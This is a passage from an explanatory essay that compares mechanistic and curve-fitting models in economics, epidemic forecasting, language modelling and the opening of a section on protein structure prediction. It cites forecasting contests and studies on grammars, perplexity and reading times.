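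DSGE models are grade 4, because economists dispute whether real households and firms behave as the models assume. Hendry calls them "the least structural of all possible model forms". He argues that their mathematics requires people to form expectations as if the distribution of future events never shifted, so the models are bound to break down when it does. Defenders would give them grade 3, on the grounds that the mechanism was sound but lacked some important parts. In 2015 Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide showed that a DSGE model with a financial sector, of a kind that existed before the crisis, predicted a sharp recession and only a modest fall in inflation once it included the financial stress of late 2008. They made these forecasts after the crisis, when economists knew which missing part had mattered. Forecasting contests are unlikely to settle the dispute, since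 they have little power to detect a wrong DSGE model.

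## Epidemics: transmission models against curve-fitting

Epidemiologists disagree much less about the basic mechanism of epidemics than economists do about that of economies. An infection spreads when infectious people meet people who can still catch it, and it slows down as fewer people are left to catch it. But models built on this mechanism have often forecast epidemics no better than simple curves fitted to recent case counts.

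### The SIR model

The simplest transmission model divides a population of N people into three groups. S people are susceptible, I are infectious, and R have recovered and are immune. Each day, some people move from the first group to the second and from the second to the third:

change in S = −β × I × S/N

change in I = β × I × S/N − γ × I

change in R = γ × I

The transmission rate β is the number of people one infectious person would infect in a day if everyone else were susceptible. Only a fraction S/N of the population is still susceptible, so I infectious people cause β × I × S/N new infections a day. The recovery rate γ is the fraction of infectious people who recover each day. If people stay infectious for eight days on average, γ is 1/8. The ratio β/γ, called the basic reproduction number, is the total number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. The number of infectious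 people rises while β × S/N exceeds γ, and falls once enough people are immune.

For a real epidemic, the SIR model belongs in grade 3. It assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and that someone infected yesterday is as likely to recover today as someone infected a week ago. Modellers often add more groups. The SEIR model, for example, includes exposed people, who have caught the infection but can't yet pass it on.

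### What early case counts leave open

At the start of an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes:

change in I = (β − γ) × I

The epidemic then grows exponentially, and the case counts reveal only the difference between β and γ. If cases double every week, that difference is about 0.1 a day. Two quite different diseases fit:

| | Infectious for 8 days | Infectious for 4 days |
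|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate γ | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Transmission rate β | 0.225 | 0.35 |
| Basic reproduction number | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Infectious at the peak | 12% of people | 4.5% of people |
| Ever infected | 73% of people | 51% of people |

The two epidemics diverge slowly. When a tenth of the population has been infected, the growth rate has fallen to about 0.078 a day in the first and 0.065 in the second, a difference that noisy reporting can easily hide. Forecasters also rarely know how many infections go unreported. If 2% of the population are confirmed cases and doctors report one infection in five, then 10% have been infected. If doctors report one in twenty, then 40% have been infected, and the epidemic is much closer to its end. Until growth visibly slows, a fitted exponential captures all the information in the counts, and the SIR model's extra parameters only add estimation error.

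Doctors could tell the two diseases apart by following patients to measure how long they stay infectious. But β depends on how often people meet, and nobody can measure next week's behavior in advance. Suppose a forecaster has the right model of the first disease, and a lockdown the next day cuts β by 40%, from 0.225 to 0.135. Growth drops from 0.1 a day to 0.01. Two weeks later the forecast is 3.5 times too high, although the equations and parameters were correct on the day of the forecast.

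Something similar happened in Germany in November 2020. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues) compared weekly forecasts that research teams had submitted to a shared website. The government announced a partial lockdown on 2 November, and testing rules became stricter on 11 November. None of the forecasts predicted the turn from rising to falling cases, and all of them severely overshot. The largest overshoot came from a transmission model that assumed each case would keep infecting as many people as before.

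### The 2015–16 influenza season

Curve-fitting suits seasonal influenza better than a new disease, because forecasters have records of many earlier winters. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run a flu forecasting contest since the 2013–14 season. *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016* (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019) describes the third contest, in which eleven teams entered 14 models. Every week from November to May, the teams forecast the share of doctor visits that would be for flu-like illness one to four weeks ahead. They also forecast when the season would start, and when and how high it would peak.

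The CDC scored each model on the probability it had given to the right answer or its nearest neighbours. It averaged the logarithms of these probabilities and converted the average to a skill score between 0 and 1, where 1 is perfect. Statistical models, which didn't represent transmission, generally did better than mechanistic ones. The difference was statistically significant for the peak week and for forecasts two, three and four weeks ahead. The four models that beat the median skill on all seven national targets were all statistical.

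For national forecasts one to four weeks ahead, the median skill was 0.54 for the eight models classed as statistical in the paper's table and 0.30 for the six classed as mechanistic. The text gives the number of mechanistic models as five, and one of the six in the table fits a parabola to the current season's curve. Counting that model as statistical changes the medians to 0.49 and 0.24, which hardly affects the comparison. Skill varied within both groups, and both the worst of the 14 models (0.02) and the best (0.70) were classed as statistical. That label fits the best model only loosely, since it pooled forecasts from many individual people.

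Models from teams that had competed before did better than models from new teams, and models that combined several forecasts did better than single ones. The significance tests controlled only for place and week, so either difference could have distorted the comparison between mechanistic and statistical models. But according to the table, four of the six mechanistic models came from returning teams, compared with three of the eight statistical ones, and three models in each group combined forecasts. Both advantages were more common among the mechanistic models, so they can't easily explain why those models did worse.

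The choice of data might explain part of the difference. Five of the six mechanistic models used extra data such as humidity or Twitter posts, compared with half of the statistical ones, and models with extra data did worse on six of the seven targets. Forecasting flu-like illness also favoured the statistical models. Flu-like illness includes other infections, and its share of doctor visits rises and dips around the new year in most seasons, probably because holidays change who goes to the doctor. This pattern appears in data from past seasons but not in the equations for influenza transmission, and the statistical models did better in those weeks. McGowan and colleagues warn that their comparisons do not generalize beyond the models submitted.

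Later contests support that warning. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) compares teams' forecasts of hospital admissions for confirmed influenza. In 2021–22, a statistical model came first, with a weighted interval score 26% lower than the baseline's. In 2022–23, a mechanistic model came first, with a score 39% lower than the baseline's, and another mechanistic model came last, with a score 88% higher. When forecasts were scored on the logarithm of admissions, which keeps the largest outbreaks from dominating the score, that last-placed model was 18% better than the baseline.

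### 324 simulated outbreaks

Contests like these cover only a few seasons, and the same wave often passes through many places at once. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, which Grégoire Béchade, Torbjörn Lundh and Philip Gerlee published in July 2026, avoids this problem by simulating epidemics. They used Covasim, which simulates individual people and their contacts, with a million inhabitants and the age structure of Sweden. They varied four features of the disease, such as the share of infected people who develop symptoms, setting each to its usual value, half of it or double it, which gave 81 diseases. They simulated each disease under four patterns of movement: constant, seasonal, interrupted by lockdowns, and the pattern recorded in a Swedish region during the pandemic. This produced 324 outbreaks.

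Fourteen models forecast the number of people in hospital 7 and 14 days ahead, starting every 20 days. The baseline was the average of the last seven days. Four models were autoregressive and two fitted exponential curves. The other seven were transmission models. Most of these were versions of SIRH, which adds a group H for people in hospital:

change in I = β × I × S/N − γ₁ × I − h × I

change in H = h × I − γ₂ × H

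Here h is the rate at which infectious people enter hospital, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the recovery rates outside and in hospital. The researchers shifted each SIRH forecast to start from the latest hospital count, an adjustment similar to intercept correction in economics.

For every forecast, the researchers ranked the models from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The table gives average ranks on the weighted interval score, and average percentage errors after they discarded each model's worst 5% of forecasts.

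| Model | Rank, 7 days | Rank, 14 days | Error, 7 days | Error, 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day average (baseline) | 0.62 | 0.56 | 55% | 100% |
| Vector autoregression | **0.26** | **0.29** | 31% | 110% |
| ARIMA (autoregressive) | 0.31 | 0.36 | 32% | 135% |
| Linear regression on the last 20 days | 0.47 | 0.57 | 76% | 545% |
| Exponential curve | 0.55 | 0.54 | **17%** | **39%** |
| SIRH, all rates fitted | 0.51 | 0.46 | 33% | 54% |
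| SIRH, hospital recovery rate supplied | 0.36 | 0.35 | 24% | 47% |
| SIRH, both recovery rates supplied | 0.47 | 0.44 | 27% | 50% |
| SEIR with movement data | 0.38 | 0.37 | 21% | 41% |

All four autoregressive models ranked lower for 14-day forecasts than for 7-day ones, and all seven transmission models ranked higher. The same was true by root mean squared error. The transmission models also became less accurate at the longer horizon, but more slowly. From 7 to 14 days, percentage error less than doubled for five of the seven and about tripled for the worst, while the vector autoregression's grew 3.5 times. An autoregressive model uses its own predictions as inputs for later ones, so small errors can compound, whereas the SIRH equations limit how an outbreak can develop.

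At two weeks, the transmission models still did not come first on either measure. The vector autoregression kept the best rank on the interval score, and the exponential curve had the lowest percentage error at both horizons. These results can both be true because ranks ignore the size of a miss. The vector autoregression usually ranked near the top but sometimes missed badly. The exponential curve gave good central forecasts, but its intervals were often far too wide, which the interval score penalizes.

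The vector autoregression also had the advantage of using the daily number of new infections, which rises before hospital numbers do and which none of the transmission models used. It received these counts promptly and without noise, and it became less accurate when the researchers added noise to them or delayed the data. The SEIR model was less sensitive to delays, and it even improved when its movement data changed every 20 days instead of daily.

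Supplying both of the simulator's usual recovery rates hardly helped. Compared with fitting all the rates, it improved the 14-day rank on the interval score only from 0.46 to 0.44, and worsened the rank on root mean squared error from 0.41 to 0.47. The researchers call both rates the true values, but that is doubtful for the recovery time of eight days outside hospital, because recovery time for people without symptoms was one of the four features they had halved or doubled. They never varied the recovery time of 18 days for severe cases. Supplying only that rate improved the SIRH model on every measure, and adding the eight-day figure made it worse again. The model therefore benefited from a correct parameter, but not from one that was correct only for the standard disease.

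Even a correct parameter value can worsen the forecasts of a model with missing parts, because fitted parameters partly compensate for what the equations leave out. Covasim simulated the outbreaks and would itself have been a grade 1 model, but nobody used it to forecast, and the transmission models were only grade 3. In Covasim, people differ in age, have their own networks of contacts, and pass through several stages of illness before they need hospital care. In the SIRH model, everyone mixes evenly and infectious people can enter hospital at once. Four of the seven transmission models also assumed a constant β, even though movement changed in three-quarters of the outbreaks. The other three used movement data but had to predict future movement by extending a straight line.

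The researchers also tried the same models on 2020 hospital data from Sweden, France, Belgium, the Czech Republic and the United States, where the pattern was weaker. At 14 days, the only single model with a lower percentage error than the seven-day average was a version of SIRH, with 31% against 38%. That version was given the eight-day recovery time and fitted the hospital rate, the reverse of the version that did best in the simulations. The median of all 14 forecasts had an even lower error, 27%.

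### The COVID-19 forecast hubs

During the pandemic, teams in several countries submitted weekly forecasts to public collections called hubs. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee summarize an evaluation of 27 models in the US hub, which found that about two-thirds predicted deaths better than a naive baseline and that no single model stood out. A combination of the models did best on average.

*Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2022) combined forecasts from the same hub over about 18 months, using SIR-type models only, all other models only, and both together. For weekly deaths, the mean of the SIR-type forecasts scored 5% better than the mean of all forecasts, and the mean of the others scored 8% worse. For cumulative deaths, the SIR-type mean scored 40% better and the mean of the others 27% worse.

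The advantage almost disappeared when medians were used instead of means. On total deaths, the median of the SIR-type models and the median of the other models were both about 41% better than the mean of all forecasts, and the median of all models together was slightly better than either. A few wild forecasts have little effect on a median, so the SIR-type models seem to have gained mainly by producing fewer of them, not by being closer to the truth in a typical week. For weekly deaths in the United States as a whole, the mean of the SIR-type models was 16% worse than the mean of all models.

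In Germany and Poland, Bosse and colleagues entered forecasts that people made without a computer model. Thirty-two researchers and volunteers contributed, but the typical forecast combined predictions from only about six of them. For cases two weeks ahead, the crowd's weighted interval score, where lower is better, was 11% below that of the hub's combined models, while the score of a transmission model that extended the current trend was 40% above it. The crowd adapted fastest when the trend in cases turned in November 2020, possibly because its members had read about the lockdown. They were also much too confident, as their 90% ranges contained the outcome only 55% of the time.

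For deaths, the crowd scored 26% worse than the combined models. Deaths follow cases after a delay, so most of the people who will die in the next two weeks have already tested positive. One of the researchers' models calculated deaths as a fraction of earlier cases. It beat the crowd at one and two weeks, when it could rely mainly on cases already observed, but lost at three and four, when the same calculation increasingly needed case forecasts.

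### Where transmission models predicted better

Transmission models have also beaten standard statistical ones over longer periods. In *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease*, Cascante-Vega, Galanti and colleagues (2023) modelled a bacterium that many people carry harmlessly but that occasionally causes meningitis or blood infection. In their three models, susceptible people become carriers and a few carriers fall ill. They used these models to forecast monthly US cases from 2006 to 2020, one to six months ahead. All three had lower errors than ARIMA and seasonal ARIMA at every horizon, and the statistical models' forecast ranges were too wide.

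These forecasts were retrospective, and two of the transmission models had an unfair advantage because the researchers had estimated the length of their seasonal cycle from the whole record, including the years being forecast. But the third transmission model had no seasonal cycle and still beat the statistical models. The researchers also updated the transmission models' parameters and group sizes every month as new cases came in, so the models could follow gradual changes.

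The evidence from Zika is weaker. Yu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Key Factors in Predicting Chikungunya and Zika Transmission*, modelled outbreaks of both viruses in nine regions of French Polynesia and the French West Indies. Their model includes infected mosquitoes, temperature and rainfall. It predicted Zika slightly more accurately than two trend-following methods, ARIMA and exponential smoothing, and chikungunya about as accurately as they did. The researchers deliberately kept the model simple. For example, they did not use more realistic incubation times, because weekly case counts could not have determined the extra parameters.

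Dengue, which the same mosquitoes spread, gave the opposite result in Freetown, Sierra Leone. Sesay, Ngunyi and Imboga (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting of monthly dengue cases using epidemiological and climate signals*, found that a time-series model for counts had a better log score than a transmission model when forecasting one, two and three months ahead. The test was small, with 32 forecasts at each horizon. It also used monthly totals, although dengue can pass from one person through a mosquito to the next within weeks, so a single total could combine several rounds of infection. The meningococcal models used monthly data too, but they assumed that people carry the bacterium for four to six months, a process slow enough to track with monthly counts.

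### "What if we vaccinate?"

All of these contests scored forecasts, which predict what will happen. Health officials also ask for scenarios, which project what would happen under stated conditions, such as a vaccination campaign. *Multi-model approach to understand and predict past and future dengue epidemic dynamics* (Mills, Falconi-Agapito and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats prediction and decision analysis as separate purposes of epidemic modelling.

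An exponential curve is as little use here as "no change" was for tax policy, because nothing in it corresponds to a vaccine. In the SIR model, vaccinating people with a fully protective vaccine moves them from S to R. If a share v of the population is vaccinated before the epidemic starts, infections decline from the beginning when:

v > 1 − γ/β

For the two diseases in the first table, the thresholds are 44% and 29%. If officials vaccinated 35% of the population, the first disease would still grow by about 2% a day, while the second would shrink by about 2% a day. Yet without vaccination the two produce the same early case counts, and so the same short-term forecasts. Officials could not tell from even a perfect forecasting score in those weeks whether the campaign would stop the epidemic. They would need the transmission model and evidence from studies of patients on how long people stay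 infectious.

A statistical model can include vaccination if past outbreaks had different levels of it. But a new disease has no such record, and for an old one, officials may have vaccinated most where the outbreak was worst, which would make vaccines look harmful. A trial avoids that problem and can measure how well a vaccine protects the people who receive it. But vaccination may also keep people from infecting others, and estimating how that affects a whole population requires an account of who infects whom.

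A transmission model is not enough to estimate an intervention's effect if it leaves out the intervention. Cascante-Vega and colleagues suggest using their models to estimate the effects of lower vaccine uptake, but the models do not yet represent vaccination explicitly. They estimate that the share of people carrying the bacterium fell from 6.0% before 2011 to 1.6% afterwards. They think a booster dose for teenagers, introduced in 2011, contributed to the fall, together with immunity from infection. The models' success at forecasting doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the booster.

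Bosse and colleagues note that scenarios are also much harder to score than forecasts. Suppose modellers project 5,000 hospital admissions without a lockdown, the government imposes one in response, and 1,000 people are admitted. The outcome doesn't show whether the projection was accurate, because its condition never came true. Modellers can still test parts of the model separately, by measuring how long patients stay infectious, surveying how many people they meet and running vaccine trials.

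## Language: grammars against word statistics

A table of word counts, like a curve fitted to case counts, leaves out the mechanism. For example, nothing in it corresponds to the subject of a sentence. Yet engineers built speech recognition and machine translation on such tables after grammar-based approaches had disappointed them. Language researchers disagree far more than epidemiologists do about whether their structured models describe the real mechanism, so this is a grade 4 case.

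### Two ways to predict a verb

An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it, using counts from a large collection of text. In the sentence "The keys to the old wooden cabinet are missing", a trigram model (n = 3) predicts the verb from "wooden cabinet" alone, so it will probably rate "is" above "are". The subject, "keys", is six words before the verb, so only a model with n = 7 or more would use it. But with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, there are 125 billion possible trigrams and about 8 × 10²⁵ possible seven-word sequences, and almost none of the longer sequences will appear in the modeller's text.

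A phrase-structure grammar builds sentences from phrases nested inside one another:

sentence → noun phrase + verb phrase

noun phrase → noun phrase + prepositional phrase

prepositional phrase → preposition + noun phrase

Under these rules, "the keys to the old wooden cabinet" is a single noun phrase, and it is plural because its main noun, "keys", is plural. The verb agrees with the whole phrase, however long it is. A grammar can also predict words if the modeller gives each rule a probability.

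In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky argued for grammars with the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". English speakers recognize it as grammatical, though it is nonsense. A simple count of word sequences can't distinguish it from the same words in reverse, because neither had ever occurred. In 1969 he called the probability of a sentence an "entirely useless" notion. Ney (2012) quotes this remark in *Statistical Approach to ASR and NLP* and writes that most experts in language processing and AI agreed.

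### Speech recognition at IBM

IBM started a speech recognition group in 1972 and lent it three linguists. Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, took over the group that summer and later told its story in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009). The group treated recognition as a choice among candidate sentences:

best sentence = the W with the highest P(A | W) × P(W)

A is the recorded sound and W is a candidate transcription. The first factor is the probability of that sound if the speaker said W. The second, which the group named the language model, is the probability that a speaker would say W. For example, "are" and "our" can sound the same, but "the keys are" is much more common than "the keys our", so the second factor favors "are".

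At first the speakers read sentences from a small artificial grammar, such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." The group therefore knew P(W) exactly and had a grade 1 language model. Around 1978 the group moved to real sentences from IBM's correspondence, for which nobody had a grammar. Stan Petrick, one of the linguists, had promised to "just make a little grammar", but he never did.

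The group used trigrams instead. Many trigrams in new speech were missing from the text it had counted, and a probability of zero would have guaranteed an error, so it blended three frequencies:

P(next word) = λ₃ × f(word, given the last two) + λ₂ × f(word, given the last one) + λ₁ × f(word)

The weights λ add up to 1. The shorter contexts leave out relevant information, but they occur often enough to give stable frequencies. Using them adds bias but reduces estimation variance, which is also why the false model predicted better in the two-predictor example.

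Jelinek's group was still "sure" that a grammatical approach would be better, and in 1987 it commissioned the University of Lancaster to mark the phrase structure of many English sentences so that it could learn a grammar from the counts. Before that, the group had tried adding the parts of speech of the preceding words, which did not help. Decision trees, which sort contexts by a series of questions, helped a little. *Speech Repairs, Intonational Boundaries and Discourse Markers* describes a 1989 test in which a tree that could use the previous 20 words had a perplexity of 90.7, against 94.9 for a trigram model. Combining the two models reduced perplexity to 82.5. Jelinek writes that the gains from trees did not justify the added complication.

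In 1987 the group began applying the same formula to translation, with a French sentence in place of the sound and an English one as W. It estimated the probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. A reviewer rejected the first results in 1988 with the comment "The crude force of computers is not science." In 2009 Jelinek described the statistical approach as clearly dominant in both fields.

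### "Every time I fire a linguist"

Jelinek is best known for joking that the speech recognizer's performance goes up "every time I fire a linguist", as the line is usually quoted. Its exact wording and date are unclear, according to Wikiquote's *Fred Jelinek*. Jelinek remembered saying "Anytime a linguist leaves the group the recognition rate goes up" at a workshop in December 1988.

His own history of the group doesn't mention firing anyone, and in 2004 he titled a prize lecture "Some of My Best Friends Are Linguists". The three linguists were on loan, and they went back to their old department around the time the group started working on natural speech. He gives no recognition rates from before and after they left, and the group was changing the task, the vocabulary and the recording method in the same period, so the joke is poor evidence about the value of linguistics.

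### Why perplexity hardly registers grammar

Jelinek's group also coined the term perplexity. The average log score behind it gives every word equal weight, and only a few words depend on a distant part of the sentence. Suppose that one word in 100 is a verb separated from its subject, and that a model with the right structure raises the probability of the correct form from 0.90 to 0.99. The saving, in nats (the unit of the log score when it uses natural logarithms), is:

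(1/100) × ln(0.99/0.90) ≈ 0.001 nats per word

Now suppose that a second model has no grammar, but its developers have trained it on more text, and it gives every correct word a probability 2% higher than before, such as 0.102 instead of 0.100:

ln(1.02) ≈ 0.02 nats per word

The extra text improves perplexity about twenty times as much as the grammar does. From a starting perplexity of 100, the grammar would bring it down to 99.9 and the extra text to 98.0. But the grammar reduces the probability of a wrong verb form from 10% to 1%, which a reader would notice.

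The example assumes that word statistics already favour the right form nine times out of ten, which is plausible because English subjects usually stand close to their verbs. If a crude model gave the right form a probability of only 0.10, and structure raised it to 0.90, the improvement would be 0.022 nats per word, as much as from the extra text. Perplexity can therefore reveal a missing rule when the model without it strongly favours the wrong form, but otherwise the effect is tiny. A better test of agreement is to give the model the opening words of many sentences like the one about the keys, and count how often it gives "are" a higher probability than "is".

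### When structure improved prediction

Grammar can also help with words other than verbs. In the late 1990s Ciprian Chelba and Jelinek built a structured language model, which identifies the phrases of a sentence as it goes along and predicts the next word from the main words of the last two phrases. In the example, the latest main word before the verb is "keys", not "cabinet". *Exploiting Syntactic Structure for Natural Language Modeling* describes a test on Wall Street Journal text that used about 930,000 words to fit the model and 82,000 to test it. *Recognition Performance of a Structured Language Model* reports fewer misrecognized words with the structured model than with trigrams in recordings of conversations.

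*Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2016) combined phrase structure with a neural network. The model generates a sentence by opening phrases, adding words and closing phrases. When it closes "the hungry cat", it compresses the three words into one unit and uses that unit to predict what comes next. The paper compared it with a plain recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary.

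The table gives perplexities. The first row comes from Roark's *Probabilistic top-down parsing and language modeling* (2001). Perplexities in different rows are not comparable because the tests handled vocabulary differently.

| Test | n-gram model | Plain recurrent network | Model with phrase structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured language model, English | 167.1 | – | **153.8** |
| Recurrent neural network grammar, English | 169.3 | 113.4 | **105.2** |
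| Recurrent neural network grammar, Chinese | 255.2 | 207.3 | **148.5** |

Averaging the structured model with a trigram model lowered its perplexity further, to 147.7, which is 0.12 nats per word better than the trigram model alone. This gain is over a hundred times the gain in the agreement example. The main word of a phrase is a good clue to the topic as well as to the verb's ending. For example, "keys" also makes "missing" more likely.

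Dyer and colleagues later found a programming error that made their model drop the last part of a phrase whenever it closed one, so "the hungry cat" became "the hungry". Correcting the error raised the model's accuracy score for identifying phrases in English sentences from 92.4 to 93.3, but made it slightly worse at predicting English words (perplexity rose from 102.4 to 105.2). Anyone choosing between the two versions by English perplexity would have kept the one with the error. In Chinese, the correction improved both scores.

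The advantage of grammar over plain networks was also small compared with the gains from better training and larger networks. In *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019), a plain network reached a perplexity of 93.2 on the English test set-up that Dyer and colleagues had used, well below their grammar's 105.2. Better training might also have helped the grammar, so this doesn't show that structure had stopped being useful. *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2015) reports that enlarging a plain network from 16 million to 541 million parameters cut its perplexity on news text by 30%, from 60.8 to 42.4, while adding grammar had cut English perplexity by 7%.

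The grammar of Dyer and colleagues also had to be trained on sentences with their phrases already marked, and they had fewer than a million words of such text in English. A network without a grammar can learn from any text, and researchers now have trillions of words of it. So developers could improve predictions more easily by adding text than by adding grammar, whether or not grammar would still have helped.

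### Better with text, worse with readers

Psychologists use language models to study how people read. Their main measure is surprisal, a model's log score on a single word. People tend to spend longer on words with high surprisal. For years, models with lower perplexity also gave surprisals that matched reading times better, which suggested that lowering perplexity further would keep improving the match.

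Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found the reverse. They tested 17 models from three families of transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, with between 124 million and 66 billion parameters. The reading times came from 181 people who pressed a key to reveal each word of ten stories, and from ten people whose eye movements were tracked as they read 67 newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler first predicted the times from simple features such as word length, then measured how much adding each model's surprisals improved the fit.

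In all three model families and for both sets of readers, the smallest model improved the fit to reading times the most, and each larger model improved it less than the one before. The relationship between perplexity and fit was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons. Much of the misfit came from names. After "Elvis", a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to 1 and so predicts a very short reading time, but people tend to slow down at names. Oh and Schuler suspected that larger models had memorized more of their training text than any person could.

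Their follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), partly reconciles the old and new results. Most of the models they tested predicted reading times better with more training, up to about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and worse after that. Earlier studies had mostly used small models that had not been trained past this point.

Later researchers dispute that memorization is the explanation. In *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), models whose memory of earlier words faded learned language better but predicted reading times less accurately. If memorization were to blame, the models' predicted times should have been too short for rare words in particular, but they were not.

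Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that people's reading speed mostly reflects simple word statistics. The eyes usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, before the brain has fully combined it with the rest of the sentence. In eye-tracking data for 2,449 words, a word's overall frequency and its probability given the previous word matched reading times best, and longer n-grams did progressively worse. They also tracked ten transformers through training, and the models generally matched reading times best at about the stage when their predictions most resembled those of short n-grams. This is a correlation, and other properties of the models change during training too, but it accounts for why their fit to reading times first improves and then worsens.

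A large model's internal layers may also match human readers better than its final output does. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) extracted next-word predictions from every layer of 21 models, whereas earlier studies had used only the last layer. For stories that people read by pressing a key, surprisals from fairly early layers improved the fit over three times as much as those from the final fifth of layers. For slower tasks, such as choosing between two possible next words, late layers usually did better. When each model's best layer was used, large models matched people at least as well as small ones did. This comparison gives large models an advantage because they have more layers to choose from, but the finding still undermines the claim that they are simply unlike human readers.

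The question was still open in October 2026, when *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese* (2026) listed memorization and n-gram statistics among the competing explanations. Whichever explanation is right, the model that best predicts text is not necessarily the best model of how people read.

### Is grammar the correct model?

Chomsky wants to explain what people know when they know a language, and he regards a close match to recorded text as a different achievement. His objection to word statistics was therefore never that they predict badly. In 2011 the computer scientist Peter Norvig, then at Google, replied that the success of statistical models is scientific evidence too, and that real usage is too irregular for strict rules. He cited a calculation by Fernando Pereira from 2000, in which a statistical model that sorts words into classes gave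 Chomsky's example sentence, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", about 200,000 times the probability of the same words in reverse. The example is therefore evidence against raw counts but not against statistical models in general.

In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued that modern language models refute Chomsky's approach, because they learn grammar from text without built-in rules. One answer is that most of them learn from far more text than a child hears, so they may not need the innate knowledge that a child does. Chomsky and two co-authors gave another answer the same year, writing that such models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If a model learns English no more easily than languages that no human could learn, its success with English reveals little about how people learn language.

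In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this claim. They altered English text to create "impossible" languages, then trained GPT-2 small, a transformer with about 124 million parameters, five times on each. They shuffled the words of each sentence in some languages and reversed part or all of the sentence in others. In the subtlest language, a marker showing whether the verb was singular or plural came four words after the verb. Linguists think no human language has a counting rule of this kind.

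Unaltered English, or the altered version closest to it, always had the lowest perplexity. This proves little for the random shuffles, because even a perfect learner can't predict a random order. But other languages used a fixed, reversible shuffle, which preserves all the information in the original. A perfect learner would reach the same perplexity on these as on English, so the gap must come from the model. For the counting languages, perplexity barely differed from the control, so Kallini and colleagues looked at the markers alone. The model did learn to count, but it predicted the markers better when they came directly after the verb.

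The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that these experiments don't compare impossible languages with ones based on phrase structure. The objection has merit because "directly after the verb" is also a rule about position, and a model could prefer it just because the distance is shorter. Kallini and colleagues themselves attribute the preference to a bias towards short-range patterns, which human languages share.

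Further experiments gave conflicting results. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) tested many new alterations in several languages and found that GPT-2 did not separate possible languages from impossible ones. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) found a clear difference, with a final training loss (an average log score) of 0.83 for natural language against 1.63 and 1.81 for two impossible versions, but it used only one training run for each. The claim that these models learn everything equally well is therefore wrong for GPT-2 on some languages, but nobody has shown that the languages GPT-2 learns more easily are the ones humans can learn.

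That boundary is also uncertain. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) cites a 2003 experiment in which people learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real one. Futrell and Mahowald co-wrote the 2024 study and have a stake in the dispute, but the result weakens any test that treats failure to learn impossible languages as a sign of a human-like learner.

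Futrell and Mahowald also reject the assumption that a model trained on strings of words can represent only strings. When researchers change a network's internal activity and watch how its output changes, they find evidence that it represents nested phrases. If that is right, a large language model is not purely crude, because it has learned some of the structure its developers left out. Futrell and Mahowald still consider linguistic theory the best description of what speakers know, and they argue that the patterns it describes can be real even if no single mechanism in a brain or a network corresponds to each one. Some of their critics, including Johan Bolhuis and colleagues, call language models "useless for linguistics".

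Even linguists who accept phrase structure should not expect it to predict text best, because grammar is only one of the things that determine what people write. After "The keys to the old wooden cabinet are", the grammar allows both "singing" and "missing", and choosing between them requires knowing about keys.

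## Proteins: physical simulation against learned patterns

Biologists agree that forces between atoms fold proteins, whereas linguists disagree about whether grammar is the mechanism that produces sentences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long. Most chains fold into one shape, the native structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read a protein's sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring its shape can take months, so researchers have tried for decades to calculate the shape from the sequence.

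One way to predict a protein's shape is to simulate the forces on its atoms and see where the chain ends up. The other is to learn from proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured. In the oldest version of this, homology modelling, a researcher finds a measured protein with a similar sequence, copies its shape and adjusts the parts that differ. Homology modelling can work without representing any forces, so it counts as crude here.

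### Why small energy errors matter

A simulation needs a force field, which Lindorff-Larsen, Maragakis and colleagues (2012), in *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data*, define as the mathematical model that approximates the forces on the atoms. Most force fields add up simple terms:

energy = bond stretching + angle bending + twisting + electric forces + short-range forces

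In a physical simulation, each bond acts like a spring, and each atom usually carries a fixed electric charge. The real forces depend on how the electrons behave, which no computer can calculate exactly for thousands of atoms over the time a protein takes to fold. The simulation is therefore a grade 3 model, with the right mechanism in approximate form.

Given enough time, a simulated protein spends most of its time in the shapes with the lowest free energy, which takes into account both the energy of a shape and the number of ways the atoms can form it. For two shapes A and B:

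time in A / time in B = exp(ΔG / RT)

ΔG is how far A's free energy lies below B's, and RT is about 0.6 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) at room temperature. Suppose the native structure lies 2 kcal/mol below a wrong shape. The real protein then spends 97% of its time in the native structure. If the force field underestimates the wrong shape's free energy by 3 kcal/mol, the simulated protein spends only 16% of its time in the native structure. In a protein with 1,500 atoms, that error amounts to 0.002 kcal/mol per atom.

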